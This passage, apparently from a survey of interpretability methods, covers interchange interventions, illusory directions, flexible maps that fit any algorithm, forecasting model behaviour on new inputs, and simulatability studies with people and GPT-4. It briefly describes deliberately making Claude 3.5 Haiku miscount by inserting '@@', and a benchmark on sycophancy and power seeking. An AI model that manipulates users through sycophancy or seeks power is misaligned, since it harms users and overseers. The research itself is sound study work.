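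This figure depends on how the connected part is scaled. Its length is only 0.45, but the swap formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling it, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss worse, but it removes the loss. However, the misleading diagonal now passes the test too. The output depends on only one direction, so the diagonal's connected part points the same way as the good direction's. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate good from bad directions in this tiny network, though not for the reason they gave. In GPT-2, where an MLP block writes to 768 dimensions, the test can separate them.

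They also argue that the network has more than one correct description. If the axes of units 1 and 2 are rotated by 45 degrees, the network computes *x* − *x* + *x*. The diagonal adds *x*, the direction perpendicular to it subtracts *x*, and unit 3 adds *x* again. In this description, the swap replaced one of the real copies. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice of axes is arbitrary in their toy network. They reply that in a real transformer, making the misleading direction look natural would mean mixing the axes of separate components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. They also think that strong signals which cancel almost exactly are probably rare, and that it would be surprising if every MLP block along the way took part. Some attention heads do partly cancel others, so the experiment with random weights seems a better argument than the supposed rarity of cancellation.

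Wu and colleagues' criticisms are stronger for the factual recall experiment than for the names experiment. In the factual recall experiment, each direction was trained and evaluated on the same single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return the source's answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the low share of switched answers in the names experiment by arguing that several components often share a signal, and that three components with effects of nearly 50% would together change the answer.

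When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they reached about 70% IIA in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, and 4% in the MLP neurons. So the two teams largely agree about where GPT-2 represents the order of the names, but they disagree about what to call a direction that works only during an intervention.

IIA on new examples tests whether someone can predict the output after a swap, but the diagonal's perfect score shows that it can't establish whether the network uses that route when nobody intervenes. Swapping the whole component is better evidence, because it leaves the component in a state that occurs on a real input. A null result could still mean that two real contributions cancel. One way to check is to look for natural inputs on which they don't cancel. If there are none, "no contribution" and "cancelling contributions" predict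 the same ordinary behaviour, and the choice between them matters only to someone who plans to intervene.

### When the map does the computation

DAS rotates a layer's activations before swapping, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any map that researchers can reverse afterwards. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as one likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

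- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The earlier network that adds *a*, *b* and *c* shows how a wrong explanation can pass. For base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 1), the *a* + *b* hypothesis predicted 12 after a swap, and the *b* + *c* hypothesis predicted 7. Because each input produces different activations, a complicated map can work like a lookup table that converts each input's activations into *a* + *b* in one coordinate and everything else in the others.

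After the swap, the coordinates combine 9 from the source with the rest of (1, 2, 3). No real input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activation that leads to 12, such as one very close to the activation for (4, 5, 3). A different map can translate the combination for *b* + *c* into an activation close to the one for (1, 5, 1), which leads to 7. Both hypotheses score 100%, regardless of how the network adds the numbers.

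The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They used reversible neural networks as maps and tested Pythia language models on the names task. Their algorithm checks whether the second clause repeats the first name or the second, then outputs the other name. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learn the task, yet the maps could still align them with the algorithm. With random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

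They also returned to the hierarchical equality task, which compares two pairs of objects. With rotations, the match with the obvious algorithm became much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network does its computation. With the flexible maps, this difference between layers disappeared, and even an untrained network scored over 80%.

One hypothesis failed even with the flexible map. The claim that a layer stores the first object's identity still scored near 50%. The map could fit over 99% of 1,000 training examples, but no more than 55% of 1.28 million. It was probably too small to hold the lookup table, so even a low score partly reflects the choice of map.

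The dilemma in the title is that restricting researchers to rotations may make them miss variables that the network encodes in some other way, but without a restriction a good score means little. The dispute over probes was similar, because a powerful enough probe can learn the task itself. Sutter and colleagues suspect that linear maps are the right choice for the names task, because the linear score and the 410-million-parameter model's performance rose roughly together during training. But they admit that they can't justify this formally, and the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy. Rotations are less restrictive than they may sound. For example, the weekdays lie on a circle, but a rotation can isolate the plane that contains it, and a researcher can then swap both coordinates together.

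The test sentences in the main experiment were new, but their names came from the map's training data. When the researchers used separate names for training and testing, the flexible map no longer worked on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still matched the algorithm perfectly, and a linear map did reasonably well. A held-out test can therefore detect a lookup table, but only if it keeps out of the training data whatever the table might be indexed by, such as names.

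### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Even without strange maps, more than one explanation can fit. Sutter and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Researchers call this non-identifiability, meaning that the evidence isn't enough to identify a single explanation.

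Circuits can be ambiguous in the same way. In the earlier example with two interchangeable vacuum cleaner detectors, a circuit with only the first reproduces every answer, and so does one with only the second. Matching the network's behaviour can't show which circuit is correct, and in this case both are incomplete, because each leaves out a detector that the network uses.

For algorithms, let A, B and C each state whether a certain pair of objects match. These two rules give the same answer in all eight cases:

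(A and B) or (B and C)

B and (A or C)

The rules "(A and B) or (B and C)" and "B and (A or C)" give the same answer on every input, so no test on ordinary inputs can distinguish them. Swapping in a different stored value can. Suppose A, B and C are all false. In the first rule, changing the stored value of "A and B" to true makes the answer true. In the second, changing only the stored value of B, or only that of "A or C", leaves the answer false because the other is still false.

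Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the first rule and another to use the second, so they knew the right explanation for each. With rotations, the correct rule scored almost perfectly in the second layer, while the wrong rule scored about 75% on the first network and 65% on the second. With flexible maps, both rules scored nearly 100% on both networks. This is stronger evidence than the results on random models, because the test with flexible maps failed to reject an explanation known to be wrong. The results with rotations also show that a wrong rule can score 75%, so a score means little unless a rival rule is tested in the same way.

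Testing more of the algorithm's variables rules out more candidate explanations, but Wu and colleagues expect that several fully correct abstractions will often remain for a complex network, especially when the proposed algorithm is simple. This does little harm if these abstractions make the same predictions about the cases that matter, but it is a problem if their predictions match on the test data and differ elsewhere.

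In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to match brackets. To compress the model, they kept only four dimensions of the vectors that determine where its second layer attends. On sequences with familiar bracket structures, the compressed model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed model often gave different answers. Someone who explained the network using only those four dimensions would have underestimated what it could do.

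### Checks to ask for

Each of these errors calls for a different check:

| Check | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Swap the whole component as well as the direction | The swap switches on a dormant unit or breaks up contributions that normally cancel |
| Swap again without the part of the direction that nothing reads | The effect depends on variation that the network normally ignores |
| Compare the altered activations with those on real inputs | The intervention puts the network in a state it never otherwise reaches |
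| Report how many answers change, besides the average shift | A modest influence passes for control of the answer |
| Choose the kind of map beforehand and report simpler ones too | The map does the computation |
| Repeat the search on random weights and on a model that can't do the task | The search would succeed on almost any network |
| Test on names, words and templates that the search never used | The map has memorised its training examples |
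| Run the same search for a rival algorithm | Several explanations fit equally well |
| Test on inputs with a different structure | The explanation holds only for familiar cases |

No single check in the table is enough. The misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 worked on new names and templates but failed when Makelov and colleagues swapped the whole block. Testing on new names exposed the flexible maps, which swapping a whole layer wouldn't have done.

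The plural direction in BERT is less exposed to some of these errors. It lies in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues recommend searching because no earlier component can send a signal past the stream at the same token. The direction also comes from subtracting averages, not from searching for the strongest effect. In the two-unit example, unit 2 has the same average for singular and plural sentences, so subtraction would have picked out unit 1 instead of the diagonal, and swapping unit 1 correctly shows no effect.

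## Predicting behaviour on inputs the explainer has not seen

Most people who rely on a network will never change its activations, but they want to know what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers that all behaved alike on familiar inputs, then tried to predict from each network's internals how it would behave on new ones.

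### Two rules that fit the same training data

Each transformer read a string of up to 40 round brackets and answered "true" or "false". Let *o*(*j*) and *c*(*j*) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j*, and let *n* be the length of the string. A network could learn either of two rules for answering "true":

- Counting rule: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), so the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
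- Nesting rule: *o*(*n*) = *c*(*n*), and *o*(*j*) ≥ *c*(*j*) for every *j*, so no bracket closes before one has opened.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | Training |
| `()))` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | Only in the test |

Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither, so a network could learn the task perfectly with either one. The 1,000 test strings all had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but broke the nesting rule, so a network that counts brackets accepts all of them and one that checks nesting rejects them all.

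The networks had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay (a penalty on large weights during training). All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the test strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule perfectly, 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and the rest fell in between.

Among these were 18 one-layer networks that had learned neither rule and instead accepted any test string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from an early stage of training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, someone who studied these networks only on familiar strings could easily have missed it.

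### An attention head that forecasts the rule

The networks produced their output at a marker placed after the last bracket, so the researchers measured each head's attention from that marker to every bracket. They called a position a violation if closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. In `()))`, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones runs 1, 0, −1, −2, so the last two positions are violations. In `)(((`, it runs −1, 0, 1, 2, so only the first position is a violation.

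A head tracks violations in a string if a single threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other positions, regardless of which group gets more. A head is hierarchical if it tracks violations in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions.

Nearly all hierarchical heads were one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend more to whichever kind of position the string ends on, which means the two violations in `()))` but the three other brackets in `)(((`. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type, and 8% had both.

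No one-layer network had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. For the 180 deeper networks, Li and colleagues predicted that a network would reject more than half of the test strings if it had a head that was hierarchical on familiar strings. This prediction was right for 96% of the networks with such a head. However, only 68% of the networks that rejected more than half of the test strings had one, possibly because a transformer can also check nesting while spreading its attention almost evenly.

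Those figures come from the networks in which the researchers had found the pattern, so they also tested the forecast on held-out networks. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Basis of the forecast | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
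|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks had already been tested, the training settings alone predicted behaviour better than looking inside the network did. For new settings, they were almost no help, while the attention head remained fairly informative. General statistics, including the average position of attention in the string, did slightly better than the head in both cases. The head's advantage is that a person can see why it might be connected to nesting.

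### The same test with English questions

The researchers repeated the test on 79 larger transformers that turned statements into questions. From "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", the network had to produce "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In every training sentence, the main clause's auxiliary verb (here "does") came first. A network could therefore learn to move either the first auxiliary or the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"

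Li and colleagues searched the first three layers of 79 networks for a head that attended to the main auxiliary just before the question began. To count, a head had to put more than 20% of its attention on that auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. They found such a head in 59 networks, and 76% of those 59 went on to prefer the main auxiliary in the new sentences. Of all the networks that preferred it, 85% had such a head.

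These percentages imply that 53 of the 79 networks preferred the main auxiliary. Guessing that every network would do so is therefore right 67% of the time, compared with 72% for the forecast from the head. The AUROC on held-out networks was 0.76. The signal is real but much weaker than the 96% for brackets might suggest.

### A good sign that isn't part of the mechanism

Li and colleagues tested whether the bracket networks relied on their attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. This ablation weakened the nesting behaviour, as expected, in networks whose heads detected violations on the test strings, but strengthened it in networks whose heads were sign-matching on those strings. Using average attention patterns instead, or ablating one head at a time, gave the same result.

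A sign-matching head is evidence that a network follows the nesting rule, although the head itself interferes with applying it. The researchers suggest that such heads are by-products of learning to check nesting, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

The paper's appendix shows, however, that the reversal appears when the researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the test strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have. The surprising heads exist, but nobody could have reliably identified them in advance. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the test strings. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken nesting for both types.

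In the English networks, ablating the heads that attend to the main auxiliary changed the average preference for it by less than one percentage point, and all 59 networks still handled familiar sentences perfectly. The heads carry some information about which rule a network will follow, but the network can apparently follow it without them.

In the bracket networks, ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on the test strings. Across networks, the two effects had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that other components can replace the ablated patterns on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that these patterns hardly matter.

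### Instrumentalism and realism

Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist. Instrumentalists hold that science should predict observable outcomes, and that its concepts don't have to correspond to anything real. On this view, "this network represents nesting" is a good explanation if it leads to correct predictions, whatever the attention heads do. They point to genetics, where observational studies have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers without anyone editing a gene. Editing a gene can also mislead, because it can disturb processes unrelated to the trait.

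Realists, who want an explanation to describe what is actually there, can accept Li and colleagues' results without giving up that demand. A falling barometer is a good sign of rain but doesn't cause it, because air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. Someone who knows this can also tell when the barometer will mislead, for example after it has been carried up a mountain. Similarly, something in training presumably makes both hierarchical heads and nesting behaviour more likely. Until someone finds out what it is, nobody can say for which networks the heads will fail to predict the behaviour. The fall in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.73 under new training settings shows that this is a practical problem.

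The study also draws partly on realism. Li and colleagues looked for heads that track violations because checking nesting requires that information, rather than searching thousands of arbitrary measurements for one that happened to correlate with the outcome.

The instrumentalist standard seems good enough for forecasting alone, provided that someone has measured how often the sign fails in similar networks. It isn't enough for changing the network, because an engineer who removed a sign-matching head to make the network less sensitive to nesting could make it more sensitive.

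### Forecasting errors from the variables a model uses

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that causal evidence helps predict model behaviour. They tried to predict which of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers would be wrong when the prompts changed but the task stayed the same. Their two methods start from a variable that earlier work had shown the model uses. When the task is to choose between two names, this variable is whether the answer is the first or second name in the prompt. Distributed alignment search finds the subspace that holds the variable, using familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.

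Counterfactual simulation tests whether the subspace still encodes the variable on a new prompt. Suppose the model answers the new prompt with the second name. The researcher copies the subspace's value from this prompt into, say, 16 familiar prompts. If the value clearly encodes "second", the model should give the second name in all of them. If it does so in 15, the score is 0.94 and its answer to the new prompt is probably right, but if it does so in only 9, the score is 0.56 and that answer is doubtful.

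In value probing, the researcher trains a linear classifier on familiar prompts to distinguish "first" from "second" in the same subspace, without any copying. The classifier's confidence on a new prompt is the score. A probability of 0.97 for "second" suggests that the model's answer is right, while 0.55 suggests that it is doubtful.

Neither method needs examples of wrong answers, whereas an ordinary correctness probe needs both right and wrong ones. Huang and colleagues compared the methods with such a probe, trained on the last token of the prompt, and with several measures of the model's confidence. The table gives AUROC for five of the ten changes they tried, using the best confidence measure for each.

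| Change to the prompts | Llama's accuracy | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names: Chinese poets instead of common US names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Is a price within a range: another currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Name a city's country: all examples from Suriname | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
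| Multiple choice: a distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter: longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. The price task shows why a test on familiar inputs isn't enough to choose a method. On familiar inputs, the ordinary probe scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, but the probe fell to 0.63 with a new currency sign. Value probing took less compute but was much less consistent, and on the city task it did worse than the model's own confidence.

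The method requires knowing at least part of how the model does the task. For multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the researchers knew only how the model selects an option, and the method did little better than confidence.

### A test on computer code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tried both methods on larger models. They asked Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b whether programs the models had written were correct, then predicted which verdicts would be right.

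For predictors trained on one programming language and tested on another, the Qwen results supported Huang and colleagues. Average AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 for the ordinary probe, but only from 0.76 to 0.73 for both causal methods. Value probes on random subspaces of the same size did no better than the ordinary probe, so the causal methods' advantage didn't come merely from using fewer dimensions. With gpt-oss, however, neither causal method was significantly better than the best alternative.

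Performance fell more when the benchmark changed. All the trained predictors for Qwen scored between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, when they were trained on programming puzzles and tested on practical tasks that use software libraries. Even when Qwen's predictors did well overall, they mainly identified problems on which its verdicts were unreliable. They scored only about 0.62 when comparing verdicts on different programs for the same problem.

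Campos and colleagues also found that swapping a variable successfully doesn't guarantee successful prediction. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict 91–95% of the time, but a value probe on that subspace scored only 0.52–0.58. A subspace can control whether the model answers "yes" without containing any information about whether "yes" is right. Huang and colleagues had noticed something similar in early layers of Llama. They suggest the model may compute some variables easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

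### Whether the findings conflict

The results of Li and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues can both be true because they concern different predictions. Li and colleagues compared many networks and predicted which rule each one follows, without using any activations from the new inputs. A property can distinguish one trained network from another even if neither network uses it. Huang and colleagues studied one network and predicted which of its answers are wrong, using its activations on the new inputs. For that task, it makes sense to examine the variable that the answer depends on.

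Huang and colleagues write that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The heads in the English networks are a weak counterexample, because forecasts based on them were only moderately good and the ablation might have missed a role that other components took over. A more defensible claim is that the features a model uses are a good place to start looking for such signals. The results for gpt-oss show that researchers still have to test the forecasts directly.

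Huang and colleagues' approach is also closer to monitoring than to forecasting, because someone has to run the model on the new input before the method can be used to predict anything. This is useful when nobody knows the right answer, but it can't identify in advance which kinds of input the model will handle badly.

### Simplified networks that stop matching the original

Many explanations begin by simplifying a network, for example by keeping only the directions along which its activations vary most. Friedman and colleagues simplified a transformer trained to match brackets, and found that the simplified version was a misleading guide to the original on unfamiliar structures. They also tested brackets nested more deeply than the training examples, which went up to ten deep. The original was right about 75% of the time on these deeper strings, and it often succeeded at depths of 11 and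 12, where a version simplified to eight dimensions did poorly.

Another simplification failed in the opposite direction, by making the network seem to generalise better than it does. The researchers made the second layer attend only to the bracket it scored highest. This version was faithful to the original on familiar strings and on new structures, but did slightly better than it on deeper nesting. A simplification that is faithful on one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore not be faithful on another.

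A simplification that keeps only the directions with the most variation favours coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. These features can be enough for familiar strings, but harder strings may require a feature that varies less, which the simplification discards.

Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in transformers trained on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified one attention head at a time, and the simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The difference was largest for predictions that required precision, such as closing a bracket or repeating an earlier name. One head seemed to copy repeated words, and simplifying it reduced agreement on them to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. Agreement did not drop in this way on more deeply nested Java, perhaps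 because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

Explanations based on learned dictionaries have a related weakness. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) divides their error into a part that no such explainer could avoid and an avoidable part that depends on the particular explainer. For sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, the avoidable part was about half of the total on familiar text and over 99% on text from other domains. For Pythia-1.4B it was about 99% even on familiar text, so a large avoidable share isn't always due to a change of domain.

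### Building a failure from an explanation

Gurnee and colleagues used their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to make the model miscount. According to this account, certain attention heads attend from the end of one line to the end of the previous one, which lets the model locate where to start counting. The researchers found that in listings of changes to computer code, the same heads sometimes attended to the characters `@@` instead. In these listings, `@@` marks the start of a new block, so it makes sense to restart the count there.

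If the heads react to `@@` wherever it appears, inserting it into ordinary prose should disturb the count. The researchers inserted it into the prompt whose next word is "aluminum", keeping the line lengths the same. Without `@@`, the model correctly predicted a line break, with a probability of 0.79, since the word doesn't fit on the line. With `@@` in the text, the heads also attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

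To test the rival explanation that any strange characters would confuse the model, the researchers inserted 180 different pairs of characters at the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat but left it as the most likely prediction. A few pairs had a much larger effect, and most of these also came from code or were separators. The pairs that received more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the probability more. Inserting characters also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was longer.

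This is a better test than checking the account on more ordinary paragraphs, because few people would have thought to try `@@` without the account. The researchers already knew that these characters attract the heads, so the new part of the prediction was that this would also happen in prose and would change the output. They also found the other disruptive pairs by trying them, without predicting them first. A stricter test would have ranked all 180 pairs by expected effect before running any of them.

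### Predictions written down in advance

In some studies from 2026, researchers did record their predictions before running the experiments. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) concerns function vectors, which are directions that make a language model perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. For each of 12 tasks, the researchers predicted a range for the average score across six models. All 12 results were above the predicted ranges. For turning words into the past tense, they predicted 0.35–0.55 and observed 0.91. They expected capitalising a word to fail almost completely, with a score of at most 0.05, but it reached 0.47.

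The written ranges showed that the researchers had misjudged which tasks the method could handle. Without those ranges, these high scores might have looked like evidence that the researchers understood function vectors. However, the predictions were about the effects of an intervention, not about how the models would respond to new inputs.

*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) comes closer to testing an explanation on new inputs. It first looks for the mechanisms by which Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that handles text and images, makes verbs agree with nouns. It then teaches the model invented nouns such as "wug" and "wugs" and tests whether the same mechanisms account for the model's behaviour with them. Because the nouns are introduced after the search for mechanisms, the explanation can't have been fitted to them.

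*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious attempt, a competition in which participants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will still solve it after changes that shouldn't matter. A change might give a triangle different side lengths but keep the method of solution the same. Participants can use the model's internals, but the 30 test problems stay on the organisers' servers.

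On a sample of problems with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a probe was right about 58% of the time (with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points). A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time (with a margin of about 10 points). Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The organisers leave out borderline cases, so forecasts on an unselected set of problems would probably be less accurate.

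### A protocol for testing predictions

Suppose a researcher claims that a direction in BERT's layer 8 encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researcher computed the direction from sentences with ordinary nouns and wants to know whether the explanation still works for invented ones.

The researcher freezes the explanation before testing it by recording the direction, the layer, the threshold between singular and plural, and the kinds of sentence the claim covers. Nobody may adjust these afterwards. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares representations in language and vision models, counts its predictions as frozen only if the researchers computed them from each model separately, before they had any score comparing the new models. The paper also reports every registered prediction that failed. For BERT, the equivalent is to compute the direction before anyone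 sees how the model completes a sentence with an invented noun.

New inputs can distinguish rival explanations only if the explanations make different predictions about them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a translation model whose training texts mention male doctors but no female doctors and no other men. A neuron that activates for these doctors could represent "doctor" or "male". More texts of the same kind would not show which, but a text about a female doctor or a male nurse would. *Position* (2026), a paper on studying how models change during training, similarly recommends new inputs that keep the proposed mechanism intact but break the shortcuts that could produce the same answers.

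For BERT, one rival explanation is that the direction encodes whether the nearest noun is singular or plural. Another is that BERT has memorised which familiar nouns are plural and can't use an invented noun's ending to tell whether it is plural.

**Write down the predictions.** They should be specific enough to fail:

| Sentence | Subject's number | Nearest noun's number | Memorised nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
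| The wug near the daxes ___ here. | is | are | No clear preference |
| The wugs near the dax ___ here. | are | is | No clear preference |

The researcher should also decide how many sentences to test, what counts as a clear preference, and what share of correct predictions would be too low. *Steerable but Not Decodable* is a reminder to also set an upper limit when the explanation implies that something should be hard for the model.

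**Researchers should compare the explanation's forecasts with those of a predictor that sees only the inputs.** BERT usually follows English grammar, so anyone who knows English can predict many of its answers without an explanation. testingthewaters had this comparison in mind when asking whether an explanation tells us more than the prompt does. The researcher could give another language model some familiar sentences with BERT's answers, then ask it to predict BERT's answers to the new ones. That predictor should also get any other information available without the explanation. In Li and colleagues' study, this would be the training settings, since forecasts based on them were better than those based on the hierarchical head when the settings were familiar. If the explanation's forecasts use activations from the new inputs, as Huang and colleagues' do, the comparison should include the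 confidence of the model being explained.

Only sentences where exactly one of the two predictors is right can show which is better. Suppose a researcher tests both on 200 sentences. Both are right on 130 and both are wrong on 26. Of the remaining 44, the explanation is right on 30 and the predictor that uses only the inputs is right on 14. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Overall, the explanation is 80% accurate and the input-only predictor is 72% accurate, so the explanation contributes eight percentage points.

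## Whether explanations help people and other models predict a network

The subtraction used for the BERT forecasts can also measure how much a reader gains from an explanation. A network is simulatable if someone can predict its outputs on new inputs, and researchers score an explanation by how much it improves those predictions:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

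Without the second term, a useless explanation can look good. Suppose a network correctly names the animal in 90% of photos. Someone who recognises every animal can ignore the explanation and still predict the network's answer 90% of the time by giving the true name. Hase and Bansal (2020) ruled this out in *Evaluating Explainable AI* by using equal numbers of right and wrong model answers, so that always giving the true answer would score 50%.

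Some researchers replace the difference with another comparison. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, divide one accuracy by the other. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers. The choice matters when readers already predict well:

| Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Difference | Ratio | Share of possible improvement |
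|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 6 points | 1.10 | 15% |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points | 1.07 | 60% |

An explanation can also score well by leaking the answer. LIME, a popular method that approximates a network near one input with a simple weighted sum, includes the predicted output in its explanation, so a reader can copy it. To avoid this, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses only explanations that pick out parts of the input, but these can leak too. A heatmap that always coloured the left half of a photo when the network predicted "wolf" and the right half when it predicted "husky" would make prediction easy without showing how the network tells the two apart.

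Researchers commonly use two tests. In forward simulation, readers study explained examples and then predict the network's answers to other inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the network's answer and an explanation of that answer, then predict the answer after the input has changed.

### Tests with people

Hase and Bansal used both kinds of test with 32 students, who made 2,166 predictions about networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as high or low. Each student made the predictions once without explanations and again with them. The researchers compared five methods:

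- LIME's weighted sum.
- Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the answer.
- A prototype network, which classifies an input by its resemblance to a stored example and shows that example.
- A series of edits that eventually changes the answer.
- A combination of all four.

LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20. Prototypes raised it by 10 points in the counterfactual tests, with an interval of about 1 to 18. No other effect was clearly different from zero. The researchers made 20 overlapping comparisons, so we'd expect about one to look significant by chance. The intervals are also wide enough that the tests could have missed some useful effects.

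A correct explanation may not help readers predict what a network will do. In one failed case, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor identified the word "bittersweet" as the reason. An edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made two other changes, and the network rated it negative. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so readers could not use it to predict the new rating.

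The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer. Hase and Bansal found no clear link between these ratings and correct predictions.

Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 1,150 participants recruited online. They tested six kinds of heatmap on three image tasks and gave each participant only one condition, so practice couldn't account for differences between conditions. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new images without explanations. Another group saw heatmaps unrelated to the network, to check whether any picture would make people pay more attention. The table averages accuracy over the three rounds.

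| Task | No heatmap | Best of six methods | Unrelated heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf or husky | 61.6% | 82.5% | 58.6% |
| Two families of leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% | 76.7% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 60.0% | 56.1% |

The wolf network relied on the background, such as snow, which a heatmap can easily show. No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that a heatmap can show that the ears matter but not whether the network uses their shape or their width. Consistent with this, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, though three tasks are too few to confirm the explanation.

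A standard measure of faithfulness is how far the network's score falls when the highlighted pixels are removed. This measure didn't identify the most useful heatmaps either. Colin and colleagues also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their table supports this only weakly, since the unrelated heatmaps lowered accuracy on two tasks and slightly raised it on the third.

### A language model in place of the reader

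Testing every new explanation method on people is slow and expensive. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced a benchmark in which GPT-4 predicts how two smaller language models will answer yes-or-no questions. The questions cover 12 safety-related topics, including power seeking, harmful requests and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They have no objectively correct answers. If they did, a text could improve GPT-4's predictions by teaching it the subject, without explaining anything about the model being predicted.

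Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and some of the phrases that fill them appear only in the test. For each test question, GPT-4 sees the ten most similar training questions with the model's answers and, in the main conditions, an explanation of each answer. Mills and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation:

- A similar question that the model answered differently.
- The model's own step-by-step justification.
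- The words that received the most attention in the model's final layer.
- The words that mattered most according to Integrated Gradients, a method based on how the output changes as the input does.

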